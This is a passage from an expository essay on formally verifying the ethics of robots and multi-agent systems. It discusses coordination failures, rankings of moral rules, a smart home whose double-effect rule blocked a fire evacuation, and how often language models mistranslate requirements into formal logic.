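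Horty's logic describes this situation exactly. Pushing is better for Whiff if Poof pushes and worse if Poof does not, so neither option is better in both cases and Whiff has no obligation to push. The same is true of Poof. But of the pair's four joint actions, pushing both buttons is the single best one, so the pair ought to do it even though neither agent has an individual obligation to push.

Adding probabilities makes the problem worse. If Whiff's designer estimates that Poof pushes with probability p, pushing is worth 10p on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − p), so pushing is better only if p is above 3/8. If the estimate is 20%, pushing is worth 2 and not pushing is worth 4.8, so in the logic of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, Whiff ought *not* to push. If Poof's designer makes the same estimate about Whiff, both agents pass verification and neither ever pushes. Watching the agents would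 make the designers more confident, since each would see the other agent not pushing.

So an inspector can find that each agent does what it ought to and still approve a group that fails. As with the two polite robots at the doorway, the inspector has to check the pair together, and a shared rule such as "push when the light is green" can solve the problem.

### Agents with different ethics

Robots from different makers may follow different rules or rank the same rules differently. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon describe how to prove that an agent follows a given ranking. They use "moral rule" for a constraint that applies in some context, and "ethical rule" for an ordering of moral rules that conflict. For example, one moral rule might require a car to be cautious by driving at no more than 30 kilometres per hour on ice,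 and another might require it to be considerate by driving at no less than 80 on a motorway. A car on an icy motorway cannot follow both, and an ethical rule might put caution first.

Their method turns such an ordering into ordinary invariants, which a theorem prover can try to prove about the agent's program:

- Whenever the higher-ranked rule applies, the agent obeys it.
- Whenever only the lower-ranked rule applies, the agent obeys that one.
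- Whenever both apply and some action satisfies both, the agent chooses such an action.

Their main example has three agents trying to arrange a meeting. Agent C cannot come and has to give A and B a reason. C would rather lie than hurt anyone, but otherwise tells the truth. There are four possible reasons:

| C's true reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
|---|---|---|
| a date with A's wife | ill, or crashed B's car | a date with A's wife |
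| ill | ill | ill |
| A is bad at organising meetings | ill, or crashed B's car | A is bad at organising meetings |
| crashed the car that B lent | crashed B's car | a date with A's wife, ill, or A is bad at organising meetings |

Mermet and Simon work out the column for A and state that similar formulas apply to B. In the column for B that follows from those formulas, the first row requires C to tell B about the date with A's wife, because that reason does not hurt B and C must not lie without need. If B then tells A, A gets hurt. C may also tell A, falsely, that it has crashed B's car. The proof covers each answer separately, so it remains valid whatever A and B say to each other afterwards. Whether C hurts anyone depends on what the listeners do, which the formula for "Do not hurt anyone" leaves out.

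The method has technical limits too. A theorem prover may fail to prove a true statement. The rules can also restrict only one quantity at a time, so they cannot express Mermet and Simon's example of a car on ice whose speed limit should fall as it turns more sharply. A later version, in Bonnet, Mermet and Simon's *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, orders the moral rules by a system of values.

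All three took part in Ethicaa, a French research project on agents whose goals and ethics may differ. The project's report, *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), proposes that each agent should be able to represent another agent's ethics, check whether the other's behaviour follows them, and judge it. The agents should also be able to build a collective ethics and weigh it against their own. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes an Ethicaa agent that chooses an action by discarding those its most preferred ethical principle rejects, then applying the next principle, until one action is left. The agent can also judge other agents by its own values, and might eventually use these judgements to decide whom to trust. Chaput and colleagues think such judgements are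 necessary because nobody can guarantee that other agents share an agent's ethics, or have any.

Agents that judge each other could catch one that lies or pushes in front of others. This would not help Whiff and Poof if each asked only whether the other had done its best in the circumstances, because both would pass. They would have to judge the pair by a collective standard, which the Ethicaa report also calls for.

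Work on groups of agents in changing situations has only begun. Drechsler and Plump summarise a 2026 study by Ghosh and Smith that combines deontic logic with model checking and tries the combination on a drone. Ghosh and Smith's models classify each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and allow for changes of context and for several agents.

### Well formed but wrong

Dennis and Fisher argue that engineers can get people's values wrong even if, instead of guessing, they consult the people affected, write down their values and have them approve the result. They cite a mistake of their own as evidence. They had given a smart home a different ethical theory, the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. Among other things, it forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one.

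They then described a fire at night, when the home could turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. They gave having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe a value of +10. The home did not attempt the evacuation, even though every line of the description seemed sensible. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights counted as a bad effect used as the means to a good one.

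Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved this description without noticing the consequence. The simplified version they print has another fault, which they do not mention. The principle also forbids intending a bad effect, and the description lists "lights on" as an intended effect of turning on the lights. The researchers who built the system could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on.

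They conclude that an ethical agent needs two kinds of check. The first establishes that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the least unethical option. They did this for a robot that follows Asimov's laws of robotics, which showed that the robot ranked its options as the laws require, but not that the laws were good. The second uses scenarios in which people already know the right answer, such as "in a fire, the home evacuates, whatever the time of day". The double-effect home passes the first kind of check because refusing to evacuate is correct under its theory, so only the scenario reveals the problem.

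Hand-written SLEEC rules can go wrong in the same way. One rule for the dressing robot requires it to call support within a minute of a fall, "unless" the user does not agree, "unless" there is an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot should need the user's agreement except in an emergency. In their language, however, the last applicable clause takes precedence, and a clause without a response cancels the rule. As printed, the rule requires a call only if the user agrees and there is *no* emergency. The rule is grammatical, and the checker confirmed that the robot's design satisfies it. Adding "then call support" to the last clause would fix it.

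Language models could write the formulas instead, but they often make this kind of error. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that leading models produce well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but that the formulas often fail to capture the intended property. In a benchmark where models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, GPT-4o's translations were well formed in 96.1% of cases but correct in meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%.

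Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these percentages are probably out of date, and they concern planning problems rather than ethical rules. The benchmark has a correct translation to compare each answer with, but nobody has one for "respect the user's autonomy", and better models will not change that. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could propose formulas, software could check them for consistency, and human experts could approve them. But the dressing robot's rule passed a consistency check, and Dennis and Fisher's smart home example shows how easily an expert can approve the wrong thing.

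A larger version of the scenario check could settle whether ethical constraints can be stated precisely enough for a particular kind of robot. People who had no part in writing the rules would describe new situations and decide what the robot should do in each. Engineers would then compare those decisions with what the formulas require. If 300 situations typical of the robot's work produced no mismatch, the true mismatch rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Some of the situations would have to involve several agents, or the test would miss cases like Whiff and Poof. Repeating the test in another hospital or country would show whether the rules also match people's decisions there.

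The people in such a test will sometimes disagree, and then no formula can match all their judgments. Some will think a robot should respect a fallen person's refusal for as long as it lasts, and others will think it should call for help after a minute. Drechsler and Plump say that formalising a norm exposes such disagreements but cannot settle them. The hospital or its regulator has to choose, and verification can then establish only whether the robot follows that choice.
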